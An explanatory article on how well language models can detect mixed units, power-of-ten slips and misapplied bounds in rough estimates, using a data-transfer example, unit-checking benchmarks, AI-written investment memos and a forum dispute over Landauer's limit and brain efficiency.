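# Can language models find misapplied bounds, scale errors and mixed units in order-of-magnitude arguments?

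## What is an order-of-magnitude argument, and how can it fail when the arithmetic is right?

An order-of-magnitude argument multiplies, divides and compares rough quantities to reach a conclusion that should hold to within about a factor of ten, which is one order of magnitude. Scientists use such arguments to decide whether a long calculation is worth starting and whether to believe the result of one. The best-known kind is the Fermi estimate, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi. At the first atomic bomb test, in 1945, Fermi dropped scraps of paper as the blast wave passed and used the distance they flew to estimate the bomb's energy at about 10 kilotons of TNT. The accepted figure is now 21 kilotons.

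An order-of-magnitude argument can be wrong even when all its arithmetic is right. Two of the numbers may be in different units, a power of ten may be lost between lines, or a limit may not apply to the case. Often the flaw isn't visible on the surface. Engelhardt (2026), in *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods*, makes this point about simulations that AI systems write for physics students, whose code runs and whose plots look smooth whether or not the physics is right. People can also ask a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, to audit a finished argument, which means checking whether it is flawed, where and why, and the difficulty of this depends a good deal on the flaw.

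### Breaking an unknown into factors

*How Much Coffee Was Consumed During EMNLP 2019?* (Kalyan, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) collected 928 Fermi problems from websites, quizzes and olympiads as a test for AI systems. Fermi problems are questions whose exact answer would be impossible or impractical to compute. The solver splits the question into smaller ones until each has a value that somebody can supply, then multiplies the values. For example, a school's weekly water use becomes 7 days × 18 litres per student per day × 516 students, or 65,016 litres. Only the first digit of that result means much. Solutions typically have two sub-questions, though 176 of the problems need a longer chain, with up to ten.

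A data transfer needs less guessing, which makes its flaws easier to isolate. Suppose an archive of 1,000 terabytes has to cross a network link that carries 10 gigabits per second. How long will it take? "Tera" stands for 10¹², "giga" for 10⁹, and a byte is eight bits, so:

1,000 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits per byte = 8 × 10¹⁵ bits

8 × 10¹⁵ bits ÷ 10¹⁰ bits per second = 8 × 10⁵ seconds, or about 9.3 days

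The natural way to measure the error of such an estimate is on a logarithmic scale. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, define it as

error = log₁₀(estimate) − log₁₀(true value).

Fermi's figure for the bomb has an error of log₁₀(10/21), or −0.32, where the minus sign means an underestimate. Fortuna and Bertalanič count an answer as correct to the order of magnitude if the error is at most 0.5 in either direction, a factor of about three. They count it as catastrophic if the error exceeds 2, a factor of a hundred. Kalyan and colleagues use a more lenient rule from science olympiads, in which a perfect answer scores 1 and loses a third of a point for each order of magnitude of error, reaching zero at three orders.

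Fermi estimates work as well as they do because the errors in their factors partly cancel. On a logarithmic scale, the error of a product is the sum of the errors of its factors. If those errors are independent and can go in either direction, their spread grows only with the square root of the number of factors. A product of nine factors, each typically off by a factor of two, is therefore typically off by 2³ = 8, far less than the worst case of 2⁹ = 512. A mistake in the reasoning doesn't average out this way. It shifts the answer by a fixed factor, which can be small enough to go unnoticed within the error people already expect from a rough estimate.

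### Three flaws in one calculation

Suppose someone divides the archive's 10¹⁵ bytes by the link's 10¹⁰ bits per second and reports 10⁵ seconds, about 28 hours. This mistake is unit mixing, which means combining or comparing quantities in different units, or per different things, without converting them. The estimate is too low by a factor of eight, an error of −0.90. That is about the spread of a correctly done nine-factor estimate, so the size of the answer alone would not prove there was a mistake. The formula in AWS's *Estimating migration timelines*, a planning guide from Amazon's cloud-computing business, includes the missing conversion, "8 bits per byte".

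Reading "tera" as 10⁹ causes a larger error, reducing the archive to 8 × 10¹² bits and the transfer time to 800 seconds, about 13 minutes. This is a scale error, in which a quantity is of the right kind but its value is wrong by a power of ten or more. The error here is −3, which is catastrophic by Fortuna and Bertalanič's threshold. In *Strategies for Solving Problems*, a chapter from a mechanics textbook, Morin (2007) gives forgotten powers of ten, for example in converting kilometres to metres, as a common source of absurd answers.

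A writer can misapply a bound without changing any of the numbers in an argument. A bound is a value that a quantity cannot exceed (an upper bound) or fall below (a lower bound) under stated conditions. The link's 10 gigabits per second is an upper bound on the rate. Dividing a fixed amount of data by the highest possible rate gives the shortest possible time, so 9.3 days is a lower bound on how long the transfer takes. It follows that the transfer cannot be done within a week, but not that it will be done within ten days, which would treat the minimum time as an expected or maximum time. A writer can also misapply a true bound by using it outside its stated conditions or applying it to the wrong quantity.

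To finish in ten days, the transfer would have to average 93% of the link's rated speed, day and night. AWS gives a worked example with a tenth of the data and a tenth of the bandwidth, so the ratio is the same. At 80% utilization, that transfer takes 11.57 days, before allowing for real-world conditions such as fluctuating networks and slow storage. *Network Requirements and Expectations*, guidance from the US research network ESnet, gives a rule of thumb of a quarter to a third of capacity for periodic transfers on a shared path with ordinary background traffic. At that rate, the archive would take 28 to 37 days.

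As a rough estimate, 9.3 days is fairly good. It is low by a factor of three or four, or about 0.5 to 0.6 orders of magnitude, which is a smaller error than the byte slip caused. The conclusion still fails because the deadline is only slightly longer than 9.3 days. The size of an error in orders of magnitude is therefore a poor guide to how much the flaw matters, which depends on the margin for error in the conclusion.

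### Why a check of dimensions misses the factor of eight

Dimensional analysis means checking that both sides of an equation, and all terms added together, have the same physical dimensions. A dimension is a basic property such as length or time, and a unit is the standard for measuring it, such as the metre or the second (Hofmann, Klein and colleagues, 2026, *Sensemaking of physics equations*). Feet and metres are both units of length, so a sum that mixes them passes this check, and only someone who follows the units will notice the mix-up.

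Bits and bytes are a harder case because both are counts. The international vocabulary of measurement (JCGM, *quantity of dimension one*) classes numbers of entities as having no physical dimension. Bytes divided by bits per second therefore have the dimension of time, so a dimensional check does not catch a missing factor of eight. Flater (2024), in *Unit one is intrusive*, uses this error to criticise the official rules of the SI, the modern metric system. Those rules treat counts as plain numbers, so a writer may not put "1 Mb/s" and must instead write something like "the bit-throughput is 10⁶/s". This moves the word "bit" from the unit to the description, where it plays no part in the algebra. Flater also gives an example about baggage. Most readers would see 23 kg and 23 kg per passenger as different quantities, but they look the same when the counting unit is dropped.

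The same difficulty turns up in software. When a user asked for bits and bytes in UDUNITS, a library for handling units, Emmerson (2014), in *bits, bytes units*, replied that information is not a recognised physical quantity and offered to enter the two units as the numbers 1 and 8. Conversions would then be correct as long as the labels stayed attached to the data, but a count of bits would look like any other number. Flater (2021), in *A system of quantities from software metrology*, prefers to treat data as a separate dimension, with the bit as its unit and the byte as 8 bits. Even then, bytes and bits share a dimension, so the slip shows only in the leftover "bytes per bit" in the answer, which has to be replaced by 8 before the result is in seconds.

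*Symbolic Augmentation Closes a Canonical-Equivalence Blind Spot in Neural Fact-Checkers* (2026) studies software that checks restated quantities against their source. It defines a unit error as a change of physical dimension and a scale error as a change of at least a factor of ten within the same dimension. Reading a byte as a bit is neither, because the dimension stays the same and the quantity changes only by a factor of eight. A model could therefore score perfectly on both categories without being tested on this mistake.

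### What an auditor has to know

It helps to sort flaws by the knowledge that an auditor needs in order to see them.

| What the auditor must know | Example in the transfer argument | What gives the flaw away |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The units as written | 10¹⁵ bytes ÷ 10¹⁰ bits per second = 10⁵ seconds | The units do not cancel |
| The rest of the text | The archive is 1,000 terabytes on page 1 and 10¹² bytes on page 6 | Two passages disagree |
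| The usual size of things in the world | A data centre's whole archive is 10¹² bytes, with no other figure given | That much fits on one laptop |
| The conditions under which a law or limit holds | "Done within ten days", from the link's rated speed | The rated speed is a maximum |

This sorting applies to a flaw in a particular text, so the same mistake can belong in different rows. If the writer who misreads the prefix puts "1,000 TB = 10¹² bytes" on a single line, anyone who knows what "tera" means can see the error from the units. If the two figures are pages apart, the auditor has to connect them. If the text never mentions terabytes, the auditor can catch the error only by knowing roughly how large such archives are. An experimenter who plants a power-of-ten error therefore has to report what else the text contains, so that readers can tell which ability the experiment measured.

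Hofmann and colleagues draw similar distinctions among the checks that physicists run on equations. Dimensional analysis requires facts about dimensions but little knowledge of the situation. Judging an order of magnitude requires reference values, which people often take from everyday experience. Checking limiting cases requires understanding how the system behaves. Their scheme deals with single equations, so it doesn't cover disagreement between two passages, which is a common way for a long argument to go wrong.

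### The checks physicists teach

Morin tells students to check the units of every answer, try limiting cases, and ask whether a numerical result has a sensible size. For example, a result that has a car skidding for a kilometre, or for a millimetre, points to a mistake in the calculation. He adds that these checks can show that an answer is wrong, but never that it is right.

Each check reveals a different problem in the transfer argument. The unit check exposes the missing factor of eight. For the size check, ESnet lists about 20 minutes for a single terabyte at 10 gigabits per second, so a thousand terabytes cannot take 13 minutes. For the limiting case, suppose the link is infinitely fast. The formula (data divided by link speed) then gives a transfer time of zero, but disks still have to read and write the data, and ESnet warns that at 1 gigabit per second or more the disks are likely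 to be the bottleneck. The formula leaves out these disk limits, which can only add time, so 9.3 days is a minimum.

Finding that case took some judgement. Letting the archive shrink to nothing also gives a time of zero, which is correct but useless as a check. According to Hofmann and colleagues, learners often pick cases like this. They call dimensional analysis "mostly algorithmic", since the checker only has to choose the relevant dimensions, and the other checks open. A limiting-case check requires choosing the limit. A magnitude check requires choosing what to compare the answer with and which effects to leave out, and a bad choice there can itself shift the answer by a power of ten. Dimensional analysis needs less judgement but catches a narrower range of errors. For example, any numerical multiple of √(length/gravity) passes the unit check as the period of a pendulum.

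Hofmann and colleagues also surveyed 31 physicists at one university. On a scale from 0 to 1, the physicists rated the difficulty for students of limiting cases at 0.51 and of dimensional analysis at 0.30. The sample is small, and the ratings concern human students, so they may not apply to language models. A model may have been trained on reference values for far more objects than any student has seen and still fail to detect that a limit plainly does not apply.

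Engelhardt recommends much the same list for calculations that AI systems produce, adding checks such as substituting an answer back into the problem. He concedes that these checks "bound the space of undetected errors; they do not close it". He also argues that delegating a calculation is safe only if the person delegating it can validate the output. Methods that let people judge AI work they could not reliably check alone are called scalable oversight, and using a model to audit arguments for a human reader would be one such method.

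### How to score an auditor

Whether such a model is useful depends on two numbers. The detection rate, or recall, is the share of errors that the auditor finds. Precision is the share of its flags that point to real errors. A flag on something correct is a false alarm.

To measure a detection rate, researchers have to know which errors a paper contains, so they usually plant them. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) reports detection rates for 177 errors planted in astrophysics papers and 180 in machine-learning papers. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and the best single system caught 71 of them. Litvak did not measure false positives, so the precision is unknown. Those 71 catches could have come with 29 false alarms, for a precision of 71%, or with 639, for a precision of 10%. A system that flagged every sentence would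 catch every error located in a sentence, but it would not help a reader find the errors.

False alarms matter most when flaws are rare. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 arguments are flawed, and that an auditor flags 80% of the flawed ones and 10% of the sound ones. It correctly flags 40 arguments and raises 95 false alarms. Its precision is about 30%, and a person would have to check 135 flagged arguments to find the 40 flawed ones.

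## Can models catch mixed units and misplaced powers of ten?

Current language models catch these errors almost every time when they are given the correct figure. There is much less evidence about the harder case of a rough estimate with nothing to compare it to. Conventional software can also check units, and the way it does so helps explain which mistakes a unit check will miss.

### How software checks units

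Unit-checking software represents a dimension as a list of exponents. If the list gives the exponents of mass, length and time, in that order, speed is (0, 1, −1), because it is length divided by time, and energy is (1, 2, −2). Multiplying two quantities adds their exponents, and dividing subtracts them. Adding or comparing two quantities makes sense only if their lists match.

Genpei Zhang built a checker of this kind for *Symbolic Augmentation Closes a Canonical-Equivalence Blind Spot in Neural Fact-Checkers*. Suppose a source sentence gives a battery's capacity as 2 kilowatt-hours, and a summary restates the figure. The checker works as follows:

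1. It extracts each number with its unit, here "2" and "kWh".
2. It maps different spellings of a unit to a single form and writes out scientific notation in full.
3. It converts the values to base units with a registry, a table of each unit's size and exponents. One kilowatt-hour is 3.6 × 10⁶ kg·m²/s², so the battery holds 7.2 × 10⁶ joules.
4. It pairs each quantity in the summary with the one in the source that describes the same thing.
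5. It compares the exponents of each pair. If the summary has "2 kilowatts", the lists are (1, 2, −2) and (1, 2, −3), and the checker reports a unit error.
6. If the exponents match, it compares the sizes, and reports a scale error when log₁₀(summary value ÷ source value) is at least 1 in either direction. For "7.2 gigajoules" the result is 3, so that is a scale error. "7.2 megajoules" is the same quantity as 2 kilowatt-hours and passes.

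The conversions and comparisons are exact. Extracting and pairing the quantities is harder, because that depends on understanding the sentences.

Some arguments name a quantity, such as viscosity, without writing its unit, so someone has to supply the unit's exponents. Cheng, Zhang and He (2026), in *AI Buckingham*, give this task to a language model and check its answers against a library of 247 physical quantities.

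### Checking a restatement against its source

Zhang also built a benchmark to compare rule-based checkers with language models. It has 1,500 pairs of sentences, one from a scientific paper and the other a restatement of it, and the system must give each restatement one of five labels. A "unit error" is a change such as "12 nM", a count of molecules per volume, to "12 mg/mL", a mass per volume. A "scale error" is a change such as "92% conversion" to "9.2% conversion". The other labels are "correct", "unsupported" (the restatement adds a claim) and "relation error", which covers reversed comparisons, values attached to the wrong thing, and numerical changes of less than tenfold.

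The score for each label is its F1, which combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

F1 reaches 1 only if the system finds every case and never applies the label wrongly. For example, a system that called all 1,500 restatements scale errors would have perfect recall, but only 240 are scale errors, so its precision would be 0.16 and its F1 0.28.

| System | F1 on unit errors | F1 on scale errors |
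| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Small language model trained on the benchmark | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Zhang's rule-based checker | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Simple extractor with a unit registry | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Six off-the-shelf neural fact-checkers | 0.41 at best | 0.00 |

Claude Opus 4.7 found all 236 unit errors and labelled nothing else as a unit error. It had a slight advantage, because two language models had labelled the data and Opus had settled the 140 cases where they disagreed. But DeepSeek's model, which played no part in the labelling, did nearly as well, so the advantage probably explains little of Opus's result.

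The row of zeros shows that the off-the-shelf fact-checkers cannot name a scale error, but they may still have detected that something was wrong. They decide only whether a source supports a restatement. Zhang translated each "not supported" into one of the error labels by a fixed rule, and that rule could never produce "scale error".

The rule-based systems' weak scores are more informative because these systems make no arithmetic errors. The simple extractor pairs quantities by their position in the sentence, so it fails when a restatement changes their order. Language models do better here mainly because they interpret the wording better.

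Two features of the benchmark limit how well its high scores apply to rough estimates. About 78% of the restatements contain an error, whereas most quantities in a real argument are right, and precision falls when errors are rare. The labels are also least certain for small errors. A human check confirmed 47 of 50 labels, and the three disputed ones all involved changes of less than tenfold. Reading bytes as bits would count as a relation error, the same category as reversed comparisons and swapped names.

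### One quantity in two units

A checker also has to recognise when two different-looking figures are equal, or it will wrongly flag every change of units as an error. The small trained model in the table, an encoder, failed badly at this. Encoders are language models that assign labels instead of writing text. Zhang fine-tuned this one (trained it further) on part of the benchmark and tested it on the rest. He then rewrote the quantities in correct restatements using equivalent units, for example changing 95 °C to 368.15 K, and the encoder's accuracy on them fell from 96.7% to 36.5%. It wrongly rejected 115 of the 181 rewritten items and called 99 of those scale errors. It had apparently learned to treat a different number as a change in the quantity, even when the units had changed to match.

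Zhang fixed this by using the unit registry to generate training examples. A program can take any correct restatement, convert its units (95 °C to 368.15 K, for example) and keep the label "correct". Adding about 155 such examples to 1,200 ordinary ones raised the encoder's accuracy on rewritten items to 98.2% without lowering its scores elsewhere. However, the same code generated the rewrites for training and testing, so this result shows only that the encoder learned these particular conversions. On a separate set of 206 scientific claims, the extra training raised the score from 0.79 to 0.83, which suggests that some of the benefit carries over.

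Larger models also have this problem, but less severely. DeepSeek V4-Flash accepted 83.4% of the rewritten items. If it independently rejected each correct conversion at the corresponding rate of 16.6%, it would have about a two-in-three chance of raising at least one false alarm in an argument with six correct conversions.

Models also make unit errors in their own calculations. *Same Quantity, Different Answer* (Atta-Duncan, 2026) tested five open-weight models on simple word problems, then restated the quantities in smaller units while still asking for the answer in the original unit. Four of the models answered at least 97% of the restated problems correctly. The fifth, Mistral Small 4, dropped from 98% to 70%. Of its 301 wrong answers, 265 were off by a factor of exactly 10, 100 or 1,000.

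One of these problems is to find the total length in metres of 11 boards, each 330 centimetres long. Mistral correctly calculated 3,630 centimetres but then answered "3630 meters" instead of 36.3 metres. A dimensional check would miss this error, because the wrong answer is still a length. An auditor could catch it by comparing the last two lines, or by noticing that each board would have to be 330 metres long. Atta-Duncan ran Mistral with its reasoning mode off, and its typical answer to these problems was 11 tokens (word fragments) long, so the result probably understates what the model can do when it writes out its steps.

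One way to look for such errors is to ask the same question in several forms and flag any disagreement between the answers. Atta-Duncan tried this on 120 problems, using decimals, fractions and different units. Across all five systems, the method raised 122 flags, only one of which pointed to a real error. The models made very few errors on these problems, so the test is weak evidence of how many errors the method could find. It does show that harmless rewording can produce a lot of disagreement.

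Models may make such slips partly because some never convert to a common unit. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked seven fairly small models questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" They measured how close the two quantities were by the logarithm of their ratio, which here is log₁₀(1.10 ÷ 1.20), or about −0.04. The models did well when the quantities were far apart and much worse when the logarithm was within about 0.2 of zero, which means the quantities differed by less than a factor of about 1.6.

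Sasaki and colleagues then tried to predict which answer a model would prefer. When one 4-billion-parameter model compared metric lengths, the true difference between the lengths explained only 2% of the variation in its preferences in close cases. Two crude cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger, together explained 76%. Given 110 cm and 1.2 m, for example, the model seems to weigh the larger number against the larger unit and follow the stronger cue.

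A factor of 1.6 rarely matters in an order-of-magnitude argument unless the margin is narrow, as with the ten-day deadline in the data-transfer example. The models in this experiment were also far smaller than current frontier models, which may convert units correctly.

Currencies are harder still, because exchange rates change over time and a fixed registry cannot supply them. *Think Right, Not More* (Chungkham, V and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model checking the claim that remittances from Kenyans abroad exceeded 400 billion shillings in 2021. One piece of evidence repeated that figure, and another gave 3,718 million US dollars. The two agree at a rate of about 108 shillings to the dollar, but the model judged the evidence to be conflicting. When a second, trained model picked the best of several attempts, the verdict changed to "true", but the chosen explanation attributed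 the difference to "minor variations in the wording and units" and did not convert anything. This is only one example, but it shows that a model can reach the right verdict without checking whether the amounts agree.

### Working without a reference

In Zhang's benchmark, the model always receives the correct sentence next to the wrong one and has to notice that they disagree. This is the easiest version of comparing two passages in a long text. An auditor checking a rough estimate usually doesn't have the correct version. "9.2% conversion" is obviously wrong next to "92% conversion", but on its own it is a plausible result for a chemical reaction. To catch it, the auditor would have to know what conversion to expect or find another figure in the text that depends on it.

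Unit errors are easier to find without a reference, because they can make an equation's dimensions inconsistent. *PhySense* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can reason about dimensions. The benchmark has 380 physics problems in 19 sets, all designed to have short solutions for a physicist who applies the right principle. One set concerns the rule that the arguments of functions such as sine and logarithm must be dimensionless. This rule holds because sin(x), for instance, equals x − x³/6 + …, so if x were a length, the series would add metres to cubic metres.

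No reasoning model solved more than 11 of the 20 problems in this set (55%) with any of the three prompts that Xu and colleagues tried. A second set combined dimensional analysis with small extra terms that the solver should recognise as negligible. Without hints, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 95% of these problems and o4-mini-high solved 80%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 30% with extended thinking and none without it. Telling the models which principle to use raised Claude's score with extended thinking to 65% but lowered o4-mini-high's to 70%. With 20 problems in a set, one problem changes a score by five percentage points, so small differences mean little.

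These results are from spring 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), in which experts re-graded the answers of models including Claude Fable 5, found that the leading physics benchmarks were close to saturated. Current models would probably do much better on PhySense too. But PhySense problems are recognizably about physics principles, whereas an auditor has to decide, unprompted, that a particular line of someone else's argument needs its dimensions checked.

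### What a dimensional check cannot see

Even a perfect dimensional check compares only exponents, so it passes any mix-up between quantities whose exponents agree.

| Mix-up | The mistake | The correct figure | Off by a factor of |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Per day and per year | A factory uses 40 MWh a day and a solar farm produces 10,000 MWh a year, so the farm could supply 250 such factories | The factory uses 14,600 MWh a year, more than the farm produces | 365 |
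| Per person and per household | A city has 1 million households, and water use is 150 litres per person per day, so the city uses 150 million litres a day | 375 million litres a day, at 2.5 people per household | 2.5 |
| Operations and bits | A chip does 10¹³ multiplications a second, so it needs 10¹³ bits a second from memory | 3.2 × 10¹⁴ bits a second, if each multiplication reads two new 16-bit numbers | 32 |
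| Torque and energy | An engine's torque is 200 newton-metres, so it does 200 joules of work per turn | 2π × 200, or about 1,257 joules | 6.3 |

Unit-conversion software will find the factor of 365 between days and years if the numbers are labeled "per day" and "per year". Mistakes involving people, households, operations and bits are harder to catch because these are all counts, and software can tell them apart only if someone has defined each as a separate unit. Even then, it needs the number of people per household to convert between the two.

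Torque is the worst case because its unit, the newton-metre, has the same base units as the joule. A unit registry therefore converts 200 newton-metres to 200 joules without reporting a problem. The missing 2π comes from the angle the engine turns through, and angles, like counts, have no dimension. Only a reader who knows that work is torque multiplied by angle will notice the missing factor.

Language models may have an advantage with all four, because they read the words around a number as well as its unit. A model can detect that one sentence is about people and the next is about households. Zhang's benchmark doesn't measure this ability, because models can find the error there by comparing the figures. A better test would give a model a complete argument that uses a per-household figure in a per-person calculation, without a correct version for comparison.

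Dimensional analysis also cannot show which quantities matter. Cheng and colleagues studied a generator in which a conducting fluid flows through a magnetic field. They started with six quantities that might determine the fluid's speed. These involve four base dimensions, so by Buckingham's theorem they form 6 − 4 = 2 independent dimensionless combinations. Both are dimensionally acceptable, and it took data from 483 simulations to show that one was enough and that the magnetic field and the fluid's electrical resistivity made almost no difference over the range studied. An argument that attributed the fluid's speed to the magnetic field could have consistent dimensions and still be wrong.

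### Mistakes in AI-written investment memos

The experiments described so far used short, artificial items. Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, studied longer documents of a kind that people use. They had four AI agents write 1,440 memos about 30 companies from official filings, split the memos into 77,272 claims, and checked the claims against the same filings with an automated verifier. The filings contradicted only 1.2% to 1.8% of the claims, depending on the agent. But each memo contained about 50 to 60 claims, and 37% to 41% of the memos had at least one contradicted claim.

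Codex, an agent running on GPT-5.5, made about 63 claims per memo and got 1.77% of them wrong. If those errors had fallen at random, about 68% of its memos would have contained at least one. Only 37% did, because the errors clustered, with an average of three in each affected memo. This helps a human checker somewhat, since finding one error in a memo is a reason to look for more.

Wrong numerical values made up 61% to 88% of the contradicted claims. Luo and colleagues don't break these down by size, so we can't tell how many were off by a power of ten. An investment practitioner who read some of the memos closely called one recurring pattern "unit" errors, but the term covered figures with the wrong sign or magnitude, whether or not units had been confused. The practitioner's review gives examples of kinds of error but doesn't count them.

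One of the memos, on the retailer Home Depot, seems to mix quarterly and annual figures, an error of the same kind as mixing per-day and per-year rates. It puts net sales for the quarter at $39.7 billion. The same paragraph gives sales of $52.8 billion for building materials, $51.8 billion for decor and $48.6 billion for hardlines. These add up to $153.2 billion, close to four times the quarterly total, so they are almost certainly full-year figures. A dimensional check would not catch the error, because every number is in dollars and the periods appear only in the surrounding text.

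The verifier had rules against interchanging quarterly and annual figures, but it labelled all three category claims "partially verified" because it could match one of the two figures in each. It checked each claim separately against the filings. Comparing the claims with each other would have exposed the problem without any outside source, since a company's sales in one category cannot exceed its total sales over the same period.

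## When is a bound misapplied, and do models notice?

A bound can mislead even when it is true and all the units cancel. To notice this, an auditor has to know what the bound limits and when it holds, and compare that with how the argument uses it. Researchers have mostly studied this skill in mathematics, where it amounts to checking that a theorem's conditions hold. By 2025 the best models graded competition proofs about as well as people did. Rough arguments are harder to check in one important respect, because they often leave a bound's conditions unstated.

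### Five ways a true bound misleads

The simplest mistake is to use a bound in the wrong direction. Suppose a survey of a wood finds 40 species of beetle. The wood then has at least 40 species, which supports a claim that it has more than 30 but not a claim that it has fewer than 50, because further searching can only raise the count.

A bound can also be misapplied to a case that doesn't meet its conditions. Carnot's limit on the efficiency of a heat engine is 1 − T(cold)/T(hot), with temperatures in kelvin, so an engine working between 600 K and 300 K can turn at most half of its heat into work. For a hydrogen fuel cell running at 353 K in surroundings of 298 K, the same formula gives 16%, but fuel cells reach about 50%. They turn chemical energy directly into electricity, so they aren't heat engines and the limit doesn't apply.

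Sometimes the bound applies to the case but limits a different quantity from the one being estimated. No signal travels faster than light, so a message takes at least 10 milliseconds to cover 3,000 kilometres. This limits the delay of each message. Thousands of messages can be on their way at once, so it would be wrong to infer that the link can carry at most 100 a second.

A loose bound can be mistaken for an estimate. In notes of a conversation with a Professor Kaplan about how much computing the brain does, Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, gives the analogy of using the world's population as an upper bound on fraudulent votes in a US presidential election. That bound is correct, but it is about fifty times the number of votes cast. Chains of estimates easily produce loose bounds, because multiplying the upper bounds of all the factors gives the worst case, in which no errors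 cancel.

Finally, an argument can combine true bounds incorrectly. If a ≤ 10 and b ≤ 2, it does not follow that a/b ≤ 5. Say a data centre uses at most 10 megawatt-hours an hour and answers at most 2 million requests an hour. Dividing gives 5 watt-hours per request, but this isn't a maximum, because on a quiet night the centre might use nearly as much energy to answer 100,000 requests, or about 100 watt-hours each. An upper bound on a ratio of positive quantities needs an upper bound on the numerator and a lower bound on the denominator.

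Interval arithmetic, in which software carries a lowest and a highest value for every quantity through the calculation, can catch the division mistake without any information about data centres. Finding the other four mistakes takes knowledge of the subject, because they depend on what the bound describes.

### Is the brain near a thermodynamic limit?

A dispute on the forum LessWrong in 2023 involved accusations of several of these mistakes. It concerned a bound named after the physicist Rolf Landauer. Erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvin. At body temperature this is

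1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

The brain uses about 20 watts. Assume that it has 10¹⁴ synaptic events a second, meaning signals that cross a synapse, the junction between two nerve cells. Then each event costs

20 ÷ 10¹⁴ = 2 × 10⁻¹³ joules,

which is about 7 × 10⁷ times Landauer's bound. It is tempting to conclude that the brain is 70 million times less efficient than physics allows. But the ratio compares joules per synaptic event with joules per bit erased, which are energies per different things. If one event needs N bit erasures, the ratio shrinks to 7 × 10⁷ ÷ N, and nothing in the calculation fixes N.

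The dispute began with a figure from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. He wrote that the brain's computation is "half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit" for its temperature, and took this as one reason to think that machines could be far more efficient. He gave no calculation in the passage, but pointed to the thousands of ions that nerve cells must pump in and out to send each signal. With the figures above, a factor of half a million corresponds to about 130 bit erasures per event.

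Jacob Cannell (2023), in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, replied that Yudkowsky "doesn't seem to understand how the Landauer limit actually works". In Cannell's view, Yudkowsky had applied the bound to the wrong quantity, comparing the brain's energy use with the energy needed to flip a simple switch, when a synapse does something that needs far more. Cannell gave three reasons for thinking the true minimum is much higher, and *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), a reply on the same forum, disputes each of them.

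By Cannell's figures, a switch that works at 0.02 electronvolts, roughly Landauer's bound at room temperature, is in the wrong state 49% of the time. (An electronvolt is 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules.) At 0.1 electronvolts it fails 1% of the time, and a dependable bit takes about 1 electronvolt, about 50 times the bound. The reply's author traced this requirement to a paper that temporarily assumes a device loses all the energy representing a bit when it erases the bit. A device can in principle recover most of that energy, so the author was accusing Cannell of applying a limit outside its conditions. Cannell answered that conventional computers do lose all of it, and that he had meant the limit to apply only to them.

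**Analog operations.** Cannell treats a synapse as an analog multiplier, which represents a number by a physical quantity such as charge and needs many charge carriers to keep the noise down. He estimates that a multiplication with 8-bit precision takes about 6,000 electronvolts. The reply's author objected that the brain's use of analog signals doesn't show that physics requires them. A digital multiplication of two 8-bit numbers needs to erase only about 16 bits, which takes at least 16 × 0.02 = 0.32 electronvolts. Cannell called this "nonsense" because it leaves out the energy a workable multiplier and its wiring would need.

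These choices account for most of the disagreement. The table keeps the energy per event at 2 × 10⁻¹³ joules and changes only the minimum.

| What one synaptic event must do | Minimum energy in joules | The brain's use as a multiple of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Erase one bit | 3 × 10⁻²¹ | 70,000,000 |
| Multiply two 8-bit numbers digitally, at 0.02 eV per bit | 5 × 10⁻²⁰ | 4,000,000 |
| The same, at Cannell's 1 eV per reliable bit | 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 80,000 |
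| Multiply in analog with 8-bit precision, at Cannell's 6,000 eV | 1 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 200 |

Cannell also argued that sending a bit along an ordinary wire takes at least about 10 femtojoules (10⁻¹⁴ joules) per millimetre. His critics replied that Landauer's bound is on erasing a bit, and that moving one has no minimum energy. A hard drive drifting through space, for example, carries its data any distance without using energy. In their view, this was another bound on the wrong quantity. The units were also a problem, because Landauer's bound is an energy per bit, whereas Cannell's is an energy per bit per unit of length. He got the length he needed by modelling a wire as a row of tiles about a nanometre long, each of which copies the bit to the next.

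Steven Byrnes (2023), in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, rejected the tile model. When the voltage at one end of a short wire on a chip rises, it rises along the whole wire together, so no copying takes place. Byrnes instead attributed the energy use of real chips to the voltage on their wires. A transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, while a wire could carry a readable signal at about 0.7 millivolts. Chips use 500 millivolts for both because that is much easier to build. Energy loss grows with the square of the voltage, so the wires lose about (500 ÷ 0.7)² ≈ 500,000 times as much energy as they need to.

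Byrnes's formula for the loss in today's designs is half the wire's capacitance times the voltage squared. With his round figure for capacitance, it gives

½ × 8.9 × 10⁻¹¹ farads per metre × (0.5 volts)² ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻¹¹ joules per metre,

or 11 femtojoules per millimetre. That is nearly the same as Cannell's limit, and Cannell had taken the match between his limit and real chips as support for his model. Byrnes called the match a coincidence. The two calculations agree on what current chips use and disagree by a factor of several hundred thousand on what a future chip could use, so checking the number against reality cannot settle which is right.

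A counterexample did more to settle it. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023), which reports the results of a small prize contest to check Cannell's claims, reproduces a calculation for a real coaxial cable 100 metres long. The cable turns about nine-tenths of a one-watt signal into heat. In theory it can carry 160 gigabits a second, so the heat is about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, less than a hundredth of Cannell's minimum.

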